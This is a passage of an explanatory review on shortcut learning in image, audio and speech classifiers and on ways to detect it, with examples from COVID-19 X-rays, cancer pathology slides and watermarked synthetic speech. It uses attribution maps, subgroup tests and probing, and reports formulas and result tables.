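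Random changes in loudness had little effect on the same detector, whose EER stayed between 7.6% and 9.0% even when the researchers correlated the changes with the label. Planting cues shows what a detector can learn, but researchers still have to test what it learned from the original data.

### When a watermark means "fake"

Some speech generators now add a watermark, a signal that people can't hear but software can detect, to show that the speech is synthetic. This may create a new shortcut in training data, because only the fakes carry a watermark. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two detectors on the 2019 ASVspoof data with identical settings, but added a watermark to every fake in one detector's training set. They trimmed the opening and closing silence for both, so that this older shortcut would not affect the comparison.

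On a test set prepared in the same way as its training data, the detector trained on watermarked fakes had an EER of 0.7%, compared with 10.7% for the other detector. On two other collections, neither of them watermarked, its EER was about 9 percentage points higher than the other detector's (23.0% against 14.3%, and 27.4% against 18.7%). Because the two detectors had learned from the same speech, this comparison links the difference to the watermark more directly than an external test of a single detector could.

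It also raised false alarms on real speech. When the researchers watermarked real recordings, it called 58% of them fake, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. A commercial detector showed a smaller effect. Its false alarms on 100 real English recordings rose from 4% to 13% when the recordings carried the same watermark. Its vendor confirmed that the training data had included a lot of speech with that watermark. The sample is small, but both rates come from the same recordings, so differences between speakers or rooms cannot explain the change.

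Müller and Debus removed the shortcut by training on two copies of every recording, one with the watermark and one without, so that the watermark was equally common in real and fake speech and gave no information about the label. The new detector's EERs on the two outside collections were 14.6% and 17.4%, about the same as for the detector trained without watermarks. Adding the watermark to real speech changed the new detector's false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

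This repair was more complete than trimming silence, probably because the researchers could add exactly the same signal to every recording. It still depends on knowing about the watermark, and a developer who collects synthetic speech from many generators may not know which clips have a watermark or what kind it is.

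## Horse photographs and COVID-19 X-rays: explaining what the model looked at

Researchers can run an intervention test only on a cue they already suspect. An attribution map can suggest one by marking the parts of the input that contributed most to a model's answer. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used such maps to find a shortcut that researchers had overlooked for almost a decade in a well-known photo collection.

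### The tag in the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object, and many groups have used it to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises hand-designed measurements of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

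The network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of one of these photographs, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse.

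The older model used this famous shortcut, but the deep network did not. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest this is because the network had already learned from ImageNet what horses look like. The older model also summarised each region of the picture separately, which made it easy to weight one corner heavily.

The tag cannot explain all of the older model's score, because most horse photographs had no tag. Many of these came from riding competitions, where the model relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. To measure this dependence on surroundings, the researchers calculated

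μ = average relevance per pixel outside the object / average relevance per pixel inside it

where relevance is a pixel's contribution to the answer, and only pixels that supported the answer count. For most kinds of object, μ was much higher for the older model. The network had fairly high values for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together.

### Passing the score back to the pixels

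Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts with the model's score for a label and divides it among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed into it, and continues down to the pixels. The rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

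where z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j in the next layer, the sum over k covers everything that fed into neuron j, and R_j is neuron j's relevance.

Suppose the score is 10, and two neurons contributed 8 and 2. If the first neuron got three-quarters of its input from pixel A and a quarter from pixel B, its relevance of 8 splits into 6 for A and 2 for B. If the second got half from each, its relevance of 2 splits into 1 for each. Pixel A gets a total of 7 and pixel B gets 3, which still add up to 10.

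Relevance can also be negative. In the older model, parts of boats that hid the water behind them had negative relevance, meaning they counted as evidence against the label "boat".

Other methods can produce a different map for the same answer. A gradient map, for example, shows where a small change to a pixel would most alter the model's score. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradient maps with LRP maps on networks that had learned to play the video game Breakout. These networks dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks to earn more points. The LRP maps gave the tunnel more relevance as training went on, while the gradient maps did not highlight it.

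### Grouping thousands of maps

An attribution map explains only one prediction. Someone who looked at the maps for a few horse photographs without the tag would find no sign of the shortcut, and inspecting thousands of maps takes a long time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect each group instead of every map.

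The researchers first make a map for every picture of interest and shrink the maps to the same small size. They then measure the similarity of each pair. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula:

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here h_i and h_j are two maps, ‖h_i − h_j‖ is the distance between them, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical maps have a similarity of 1. Researchers usually keep only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours.

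Next, spectral clustering looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It uses the matrix

L = I − D⁻¹S

where S contains the similarities, D contains each map's total similarity to the others, and I is the identity matrix. If the maps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four of this matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise its structure) are zero. If there are a few weak links, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. This jump, called an eigengap, indicates how many groups there are. A person then looks at examples from each group and judges whether the model used a reasonable cue.

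SpRAy found four groups for the older model's horse photographs. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on the tag in the other two. The tag produced two groups because the maps for portrait and landscape photographs looked different, so one shortcut can appear as several strategies.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. When they padded the photographs differently, the network's output changed a lot, which confirmed the finding. They had added the strips themselves, so looking through the original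 photographs would not have revealed the shortcut.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the grouped maps in two dimensions, where a person can look for clusters.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Researchers could combine maps with other checks when studying early COVID-19 X-ray models. Many of these models learned from infected patients in one collection and uninfected patients in another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this design and compared it with one that used more similar sources.

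| Dataset | COVID-19 images | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408, from scientific papers and websites | 112,120, from the US National Institutes of Health |
| II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

In both datasets, every image's source gives away its label, so a rule using only the source would have an AUC of 1.

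Networks trained on Dataset I did well on held-out images from that dataset but lost half of their performance on Dataset II. If performance is measured from an AUC of 0.5, a fall from 1 to 0.75 would be a loss of half. Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I, although Dataset II's images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. These two groups of images still weren't comparable because they came from different periods and a different mix of hospitals.

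DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. It was just as large in simpler models, so network size was not the cause. The COVID-19 images in scientific papers probably showed clearer signs of disease than the Spanish ones, which were labelled from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. According to *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* in Physics World, the team audited hundreds of models to allow for chance differences in training.

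### What the maps and generated images revealed

The external test showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cues. To look for them, DeGrave and colleagues made attribution maps with a method called expected gradients:

φ_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i]

Here x_i is a pixel in the X-ray and x′_i is the same pixel in a randomly chosen comparison image. The last term measures how much a small change to that pixel changes the model's score f. The method calculates this term at random points along a gradual blend from the comparison image to the X-ray, and E is the average over many random comparison images and points. The researchers used training images without COVID-19 for comparison, so their maps show which parts of an X-ray made its score differ from the scores of those images.

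Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows added to images for publication, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in the last four places.

The researchers also trained two generative networks, one to redraw X-rays without COVID-19 so they resembled X-rays with it, and the other to do the reverse. Each learned to produce images that a third network could not distinguish from real ones of the target group. During training, converting a redrawn image back also had to recover the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

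The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as expected from real signs of the disease, but the networks also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders. DeGrave and colleagues gave the redrawn images to their classifiers to check whether they relied on these differences, and the classifiers usually assigned the images to the new group. The redrawing had evidently changed cues that the classifiers used, although this test could not separate the effect of the lungs from that of the letters.

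An intervention test did separate them. The researchers swapped the left–right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 on the positive image and rose by 13.85 on the negative one, which means the estimated odds fell by a factor of about 280 and rose by a factor of about a million, respectively.

Any pasted patch can disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and the reported p-value implies that only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did. In an X-ray without COVID-19, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the score far more than most random patches did. The marker figures come from one pair of images, so they show that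 the effect can be very large but not how large it usually is.

The attribution maps and image edits also help to interpret the external result. The difference in shoulder position appeared in both datasets, so it could help a model at the outside site, as chest drains could. Other networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and these could act as shortcuts if they were linked to infection in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much each cue contributed to the models' remaining performance on Dataset II.

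### Can maps be trusted?

An attribution map can look convincing but reveal little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroys what it has learned. If a map explains the network, this replacement should change the map. Maps from some methods barely changed, apparently because those methods mostly traced edges in the image. Other methods passed the test, so the result is a reason to check a mapping method before using it, not to reject all maps.

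In practice, people can also fail to spot a shortcut they aren't looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted cues. They found that three kinds of explanation, including attribution maps, were ineffective for detecting a cue the user did not already know about. Cues without a clear location, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to find. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a spurious cue when it did not.

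Maps that highlight the right area can be falsely reassuring too. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes work by Bassi and Attux, who found signs of bias in the dataset even though LRP maps of a COVID-19 model highlighted areas that radiologists had also marked as important. The glaucoma experiment with enlarged discs showed how this can happen.

An attribution map can be useful even if it only suggests a hypothesis, which another test can then confirm. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers. Intervention tests like these will usually expose false alarms, but they help less with shortcuts the maps miss, because nobody will test a cue that the maps failed to suggest.

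Other checks look for cues that affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to recognise differences only in sharpness or only in contrast. If one of these networks can separate the positive and negative images in a dataset, that property is linked to the label. The researchers found both links in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection, but neither in three other collections. As with the measured properties of the ASVspoof recordings, somebody has to choose which properties to test in advance.

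### Testing detection methods on planted shortcuts

Researchers need models with known shortcuts to measure how often a detection method misses one. They link a cue to the label in the training data, then check whether the trained model performs worse when the cue is absent. If it does, the model has learned the shortcut and the detection method should report it. They also need control models without the shortcut, because otherwise a method that always raises an alarm would get a perfect score.

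The cues can also occur naturally. *SpurBreast* (2025) uses real breast MRI scans and links the label to either the strength of the scanner's magnet or the orientation of the image. Magnet strength affects the whole scan, so a detection method that looks for a suspicious region may miss it.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted shortcuts in sound recordings used to train classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars or liquids. They paired each sound with another that often occurs with it, such as laughter with applause. They trained one model on applause clips that all contained laughter and another on applause clips without any, and did the same for the other four pairs. Every dataset had 500 clips of each of the five sounds.

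To explain a model's answer, the researchers divided an audio clip into 0.1-second slices, silenced different combinations of them and recorded how the model's output changed. A second model used these results to estimate how important each slice was. The researchers then kept roughly the most important 10% of the clip, silenced the rest and used six audio-language models to describe the remaining sound in words.

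They repeated this for 30 clips of each sound. For each sound, a text model then reduced each audio-language model's descriptions to five recurring concepts that distinguished it from the other sounds. The final list included only concepts that at least three of the six models had produced. Readers of the list don't need to know which cue to expect, so the method addresses part of Adebayo and colleagues' objection.

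The table shows average recall, which is the mean of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that a model classified correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Sound and planted cue | Trained with cue: tested with / without it | Trained without cue: tested with / without it | Cue in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 | "Laughter" (5 of 6) |
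| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 | "Male Speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 | "Continuous Sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 | None |

Four models trained with a cue did significantly worse without it, so Bolaños and colleagues counted those four shortcuts as learned. Their method identified three of them clearly. For birds it produced only "Continuous Sound", though someone who listened to the clips could probably tell that this meant wind. The dog model had not learned to rely on clocks, and the method correctly reported no clock. It also did not report the planted cue for any of the five models trained without one.

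The bird shortcut may also have been weaker than it first appears. The tests with and without wind used different bird recordings, and the windy ones may have been easier, since even the model trained without wind did 0.083 better on them. Subtracting 0.083 from the difference of 0.176 for the model trained with wind leaves about 0.09, the smallest effect of the four by this measure. The estimate is rough because there were about 50 test clips of each sound, but it suggests that the method's explanation may have been vaguest for the weakest shortcut.

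A developer using the method on an unfamiliar model would also have to deal with misleading concepts. The list for the applause model trained without laughter included "Explosion" and "Beep", and the list for the dog model included "Sneezing". The researchers traced some of these to mistakes by the audio-language models. They were checking only for the planted cue, so they didn't count these concepts as false alarms, but a developer might spend time investigating them.

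Combining six models had drawbacks as well as benefits. Audio Flamingo Next identified the expected concept for all ten classifiers, but the vote discarded one of those concepts, wind, because no other model had named it. Qwen3-Omni identified the expected concept for only two of the five classifiers trained with a cue, and a developer who did not know the answers could not have known which model to trust.

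The method is also designed to find important moments, so it may have trouble detecting a cue that lasts for the whole recording, such as the background noise in the Pitt recordings. A masked-input test on silence would be a better check for that noise.

### Finding a shortcut and then removing it

Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a much harder test. They trained image networks on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations, then tried to identify the images that contained the cue and correct the networks. In the first four rows of this table, the cue matched the label in 98% of the 1,000 images used for training and model selection. The follicle images, which show structures in the ovary, had a weaker, naturally occurring correlation.

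| Task and cue | Accuracy on held-out images with the same correlation | Average group accuracy on test images | After the best correction method overall | Usable labels from SpRAy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% | Yes |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% | Partly |
| Blond hair; gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% | No |
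| Cancer on tissue slides; hospital's colour tint | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | No |
| Follicle maturity; follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 83.9% | Partly |

Average group accuracy weights each combination of label and cue equally, so the rare images whose cue suggests the wrong label count as much as the common ones. The second column therefore shows failures that the first does not.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly for background brightness but poorly for subtler cues. Ten of the non-smiling face images had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 images in the watermark group, but only 6 of them had the watermark. The researchers found no usable grouping for gender.

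Sometimes SpRAy grouped images by something the researchers had not planted. It separated the tissue slides that had a black bar across them from the rest, and grouped the photographs of faces by background colour. The black bar appeared in only one class, so it could have been another shortcut that a developer would want to know about. Delzer and Bender treat both cues as distractions from the planted one, and did not test whether the networks relied on either.

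Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so even the successful results required the researchers to plot the maps in many different ways and outline the groups by hand. They knew what cue they were looking for and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced the results. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding about unknown cues. Still, noticing that a shortcut exists is easier than labelling every image correctly, and a few revealing examples may be enough for an intervention test.

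The best correction method overall was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no labels for the cue. It uses a generative model to change an image slightly and realistically so that the network's answer flips. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If a bolder watermark changes the network's answer to "smiling" but the mouth is the same, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling". Adding the altered image to the training data weakens the link between the watermark and the label.

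CFKD achieved the highest average group accuracy in six of nine experiments. A network trained on balanced data served as its teacher in place of a human expert, and this extra source of reliable answers may explain part of its lead. CFKD brought no improvement in another version of the tissue-slide experiment, and the researchers could not work out why because they lacked the expertise to judge the altered slides.

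Most of the other methods needed labels for which images contained the cue, so SpRAy's errors affected them. One of them, RR-ClArC, penalises a network for responding to the cue. It raised average group accuracy on the follicle images from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct cue labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

Choosing between corrected networks was also difficult. In every dataset except the follicle images, the images set aside for this choice included only two from each rare group, so a network's accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. As a result, the researchers sometimes selected a network that did worse on the test images than another they had already trained.

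## Cancer slides: testing within subgroups

An attribution map cannot separate two cues that lie in the same part of an image. This is a common problem on slides of tumour tissue, where the signs of different mutations can appear in the same cells. A subgroup test can help, in which researchers sort the test cases by the suspected cue and measure the model's performance within each group.

Pathologists examine thin slices of a tumour under a microscope, usually after staining them with two dyes. Laboratories run separate tests for molecular markers, such as mutations that affect the choice of drug. Many research groups have trained networks to predict these markers from the stained slide alone, which would be faster and cheaper than running the separate tests.

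A 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, led from the University of Warwick, compared leading models of this kind. It covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Many of the models had high overall accuracy, but the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy fell substantially within subgroups, such as high-grade breast cancers.

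The researchers' main example is a mutation in the gene BRAF, which in colorectal cancer often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI). MSI is a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA, caused by a failure of the cell's repair system. Popa, Șiancu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* that tumours with a BRAF mutation often switch off many other genes, and if one of these is the repair gene MLH1, the tumour develops MSI too. Tumours with MSI tend to look distinctive, with many immune cells and pools of mucus, so a network can predict BRAF mutations fairly well by recognising MSI.

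Such a network would give false positives for tumours that have MSI but no BRAF mutation, including many caused by the inherited condition Lynch syndrome. It would also miss BRAF mutations in tumours without MSI. The two markers call for different treatments, and the Warwick team warns in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* that confusing them would misguide treatment.

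### Holding the cue constant

Popa and colleagues report that in non-inherited colorectal cancer, 10–15% of tumours have a BRAF mutation and 10–20% have MSI. About 30% of those with MSI also have the mutation. At the midpoint of each range, 1,000 patients would divide roughly as follows.

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 45 | 105 |
| No MSI | 80 | 770 |

A model that detects only MSI would flag 45 of the 125 patients with the BRAF mutation (36%) and 105 of the 875 without it (12%). Its AUC for BRAF would be 0.62, which looks like a modest ability to detect the mutation.

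For a subgroup test, the researchers choose a suspected cue, here MSI, and hold it constant by using each test patient's laboratory result to separate those with MSI from those without. They then recalculate the AUC in each group, with a confidence interval. The MSI-only model gives everyone in a group the same prediction, so its AUC is 0.5 in both. A model that detects the BRAF mutation itself would still have an AUC above 0.5. Matching also holds a cue constant, but it discards patients, while a subgroup test can use them all.

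In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 731 patients to predict many mutations at once, and tested it on 645 patients from two other cohorts. Its AUC for BRAF was 0.78 across all the test patients, but only between 0.60 and 0.70 among those without MSI. The network therefore seems to have relied heavily on the appearance of MSI, though it may also have found some sign of the mutation itself. When a pathologist reviewed the image areas that contributed most, one candidate for such a sign was tumour budding, in which small clusters of cells break away from the tumour's edge.

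The evidence for this second signal is weak, because only 39 test patients had a BRAF mutation without MSI. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.65 would extend about 0.10 either way. Gustav and colleagues give a standard deviation of only 0.01 for the overall AUC of 0.78, but that measures variation among seven trained versions of the network on the same patients, not how much the result might change with different patients.

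Removing MSI from the markers that the network was trained to predict barely changed its AUC for BRAF, which was 0.82 instead of 0.83 in one test cohort and 0.76 instead of 0.77 in the other. The visible features of MSI were still in the slides, and they still helped to predict the BRAF labels.

Attribution maps would not have shown whether the network was using MSI to predict BRAF mutation. In one tumour with MSI but no BRAF mutation, the network gave high scores for both, and its two maps highlighted similar areas.

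The Warwick team also compared its models with a much simpler predictor, tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. For some markers, the models were just over 80% accurate, while grade alone was about 75% accurate. As in the COVID-19 study's comparison with a symptom questionnaire, the models may add little to what doctors already know. This comparison doesn't show that the models rely on grade, but the fall in accuracy among high-grade breast cancers is better evidence that they do, because grade can't distinguish between patients who all have the same grade.

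Some models do remain predictive within a single grade. *Prediction of OncotypeDX recurrence score using hematoxylin and eosin-stained whole slide images* describes a network that predicts whether a gene-based test will rate a breast cancer as likely to return. In three sets of patients, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.78 within grade 2 and 0.75 to 0.83 within grade 3, so it must have used something besides grade. But the highest AUC, 0.825, had a confidence interval from 0.577 to 0.975. The researchers reported no AUC for grade 1 because only seven grade 1 patients were at high risk.

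### How an average hides a failing group

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example of a failing subgroup, in a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain, so that the team could measure the network's performance on each group separately.

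The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. About 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so these cases dominated the overall score. If both groups had the same comparison images, the overall figure should have been about 0.91, so the researchers may have used slightly different images to calculate it. The patients without a drain had not yet received treatment, and an untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening.

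Worst-group accuracy makes this kind of failure visible. Researchers usually define a group as one combination of label and cue, such as collapsed lungs without a drain. If group g makes up a share p_g of the test cases and the model's accuracy in it is a_g, then

average accuracy = Σ_g p_g × a_g

worst-group accuracy = min_g a_g

A group with 5% of the cases can lower average accuracy by at most five percentage points, even if the model gets every one of them wrong. In the invented X-ray example, the marker model had an average accuracy of 90% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while the disease model scored 80% on both. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can also be large for real images. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports an average of 76.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% for the same set of classifiers.

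A low score in one group does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the cases in that group may be harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. A shortcut more likely explains the drain result, because a missing drain does not itself make a collapsed lung harder to see. Kina and Petersen's later experiment, in which misleading drains reversed a network's ranking, supports that explanation.

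Chance can also make the worst group look bad, especially when there are many small groups. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups of 25 images. The lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will typically be about 64%. Developers who find a failing group by comparing many groups should retest it on new images before concluding that something is wrong.

### When the correlation comes from biology

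Gustav and colleagues regard the appearance of MSI as part of an integrated set of tissue changes that accompany several related mutations, not as a confounder. The link between BRAF and MSI comes from the way tumours develop, so it should persist at a hospital with a different scanner. It would not count as a spurious correlation under the narrower definition, which requires the link to come from data collection.

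The link between MSI and BRAF mutations can still become less useful when the mix of patients changes. Popa and colleagues report that MSI occurs in up to 20% of stage II colorectal cancers but only 4–5% of those that have spread to other organs. Suppose the number of patients with MSI in the table falls from 150 to 45 in 1,000, while the BRAF mutation rate stays the same among patients with MSI and among those without it. The MSI-only model would detect 13% of the BRAF mutations instead of 36%, and its AUC would fall from 0.62 to 0.55.

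Whether this matters depends on how doctors use the model. A model that relies partly on MSI could help a laboratory decide which tumours to test first, as long as the laboratory's patients resemble those in the study. It would be a poor basis for choosing a drug that targets BRAF mutations. Popa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest training models to predict BRAF separately in tumours with and without MSI.

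### Searching for groups automatically

A subgroup test requires a record of the suspected cue for each case, which often doesn't exist. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried k-means clustering, a simple method that groups images by how similarly the network represents them. It split the images of collapsed lungs into a cluster with many errors, where 17% had a drain, and one with few errors, where 84% did. The method worked less well on bone X-rays, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

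*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes a later search that also pointed to drains and helped explain a difference in performance between men and women. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers made drains equally common in both groups.

Real data has no labels for hidden groups, as *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) points out, so researchers often test these searches on datasets with known failing groups. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on four such datasets, including Waterbirds, where the failing groups are birds whose background suggests the wrong label. For each failing group, they took the best-matching group each method had found and counted how many of that group's ten most typical images belonged to the failing group. The table gives the average share.

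| Method | Waterbirds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78–0.83 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.95–1.00 |

The first five rows are for an ordinary network. Domino, which groups images with similar content and similar mistakes, did best on three of the four datasets. But this measure overstates how well the methods would work in practice, because a developer who did not know the failing groups could not pick out the best match. Counting only the ten most typical images also raises the scores. When Konforti and colleagues counted every image in Domino's matched groups on Waterbirds, only 5% belonged to the failing groups.

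CB-SLICE, the researchers' own method, did much better, but it needs a network that first predicts concepts people have named, such as a bird's size, and then chooses a label using only those predictions. CB-SLICE groups the network's errors by the concepts behind them. On Waterbirds, it traced one set of errors to landbirds that the network had wrongly judged to be medium-sized, a more specific explanation than the background alone. However, the list of concepts already included the background, so CB-SLICE had labels for a cue that a developer might have overlooked.

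*UNBOX* (2026) describes a method that needs only a network's output scores. It generates images that the network confidently assigns to a class, and a second model describes them in words. Recurring descriptions suggest cues the network may be using. The researchers used these cues to sort the Waterbirds images into groups, then retrained a classifier to do well on every group. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6%. This is indirect evidence that the groups were right, because retraining can help even if some images are in the wrong group.

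*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that searches grouping images by a network's internal features can also miss differences in how a machine produced the image, because training encourages the network to ignore variation that does not help with its task.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried an automatic search on ordinary medical data. Using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, they trained a network to detect enlarged hearts. They then divided the 22,281 test images into 15 groups based on the network's predictions and image features extracted by a separate, non-medical model. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded details such as age, sex and the direction of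 the X-ray beam.

The search method probably accounts for part of the wider range. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the network classified almost every image as showing an enlarged heart, so it correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. The search used the network's predictions to form the groups, so it could put images with high scores together, and any such group will contain many false positives. AUC is less sensitive to this effect. It differed significantly from the AUC of the remaining images in only one of the 15 groups, the one with the lowest accuracy.

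The search still produced useful leads. Pacemakers were common among the labelled images in another group with low accuracy, and a pacemaker could reveal a heart problem much as a drain reveals a collapsed lung. Only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so an intervention test would be needed to establish whether the network relied on them. Other differences remained unexplained. The network caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one group but only 15% in another with similar recorded details. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that medical experts examine such images to find out what differs.

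## Age and race in chest X-rays: does the model use what it encodes?

A subgroup test can show that an X-ray classifier makes more mistakes on older patients, but not whether its use of age causes those mistakes. Age is harder to investigate than a chest drain or a printed marker because it affects the whole image, so researchers can't simply edit it out. It can also be legitimate medical evidence, since many diseases become more common with age.

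A network encodes an attribute, such as age, if researchers can recover it from the network's internal features, the numbers its last layer uses to compute an answer. It uses the attribute if its answers depend on that information. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, warns that neither encoding nor a performance gap between groups is enough to show that a network uses an attribute.

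### What probing can show

Researchers measure what a trained network encodes by probing it, which means freezing its weights, replacing its last layer with a small new predictor, and training only that predictor to recover an attribute such as age. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) probed networks they had trained on the NIH chest X-rays to detect disease. The probes estimated patients' ages with an average error of 11.3 to 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The disease networks had therefore encoded some of the information about age in the images.

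Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, added a control that shows how little this proves. They probed four networks for race on Stanford's X-rays. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| Network that supplied the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
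| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it could not have learned a link between race and disease. Its features still predicted race as well as those of the disease networks.

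A network can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose its disease score is a + b, where a and b are two internal features. If being male raises a and lowers b by the same amount, a probe can recover sex from a − b, but sex has no effect on the score. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute. A failed probe is reassuring only if the probe was good enough to find the information.

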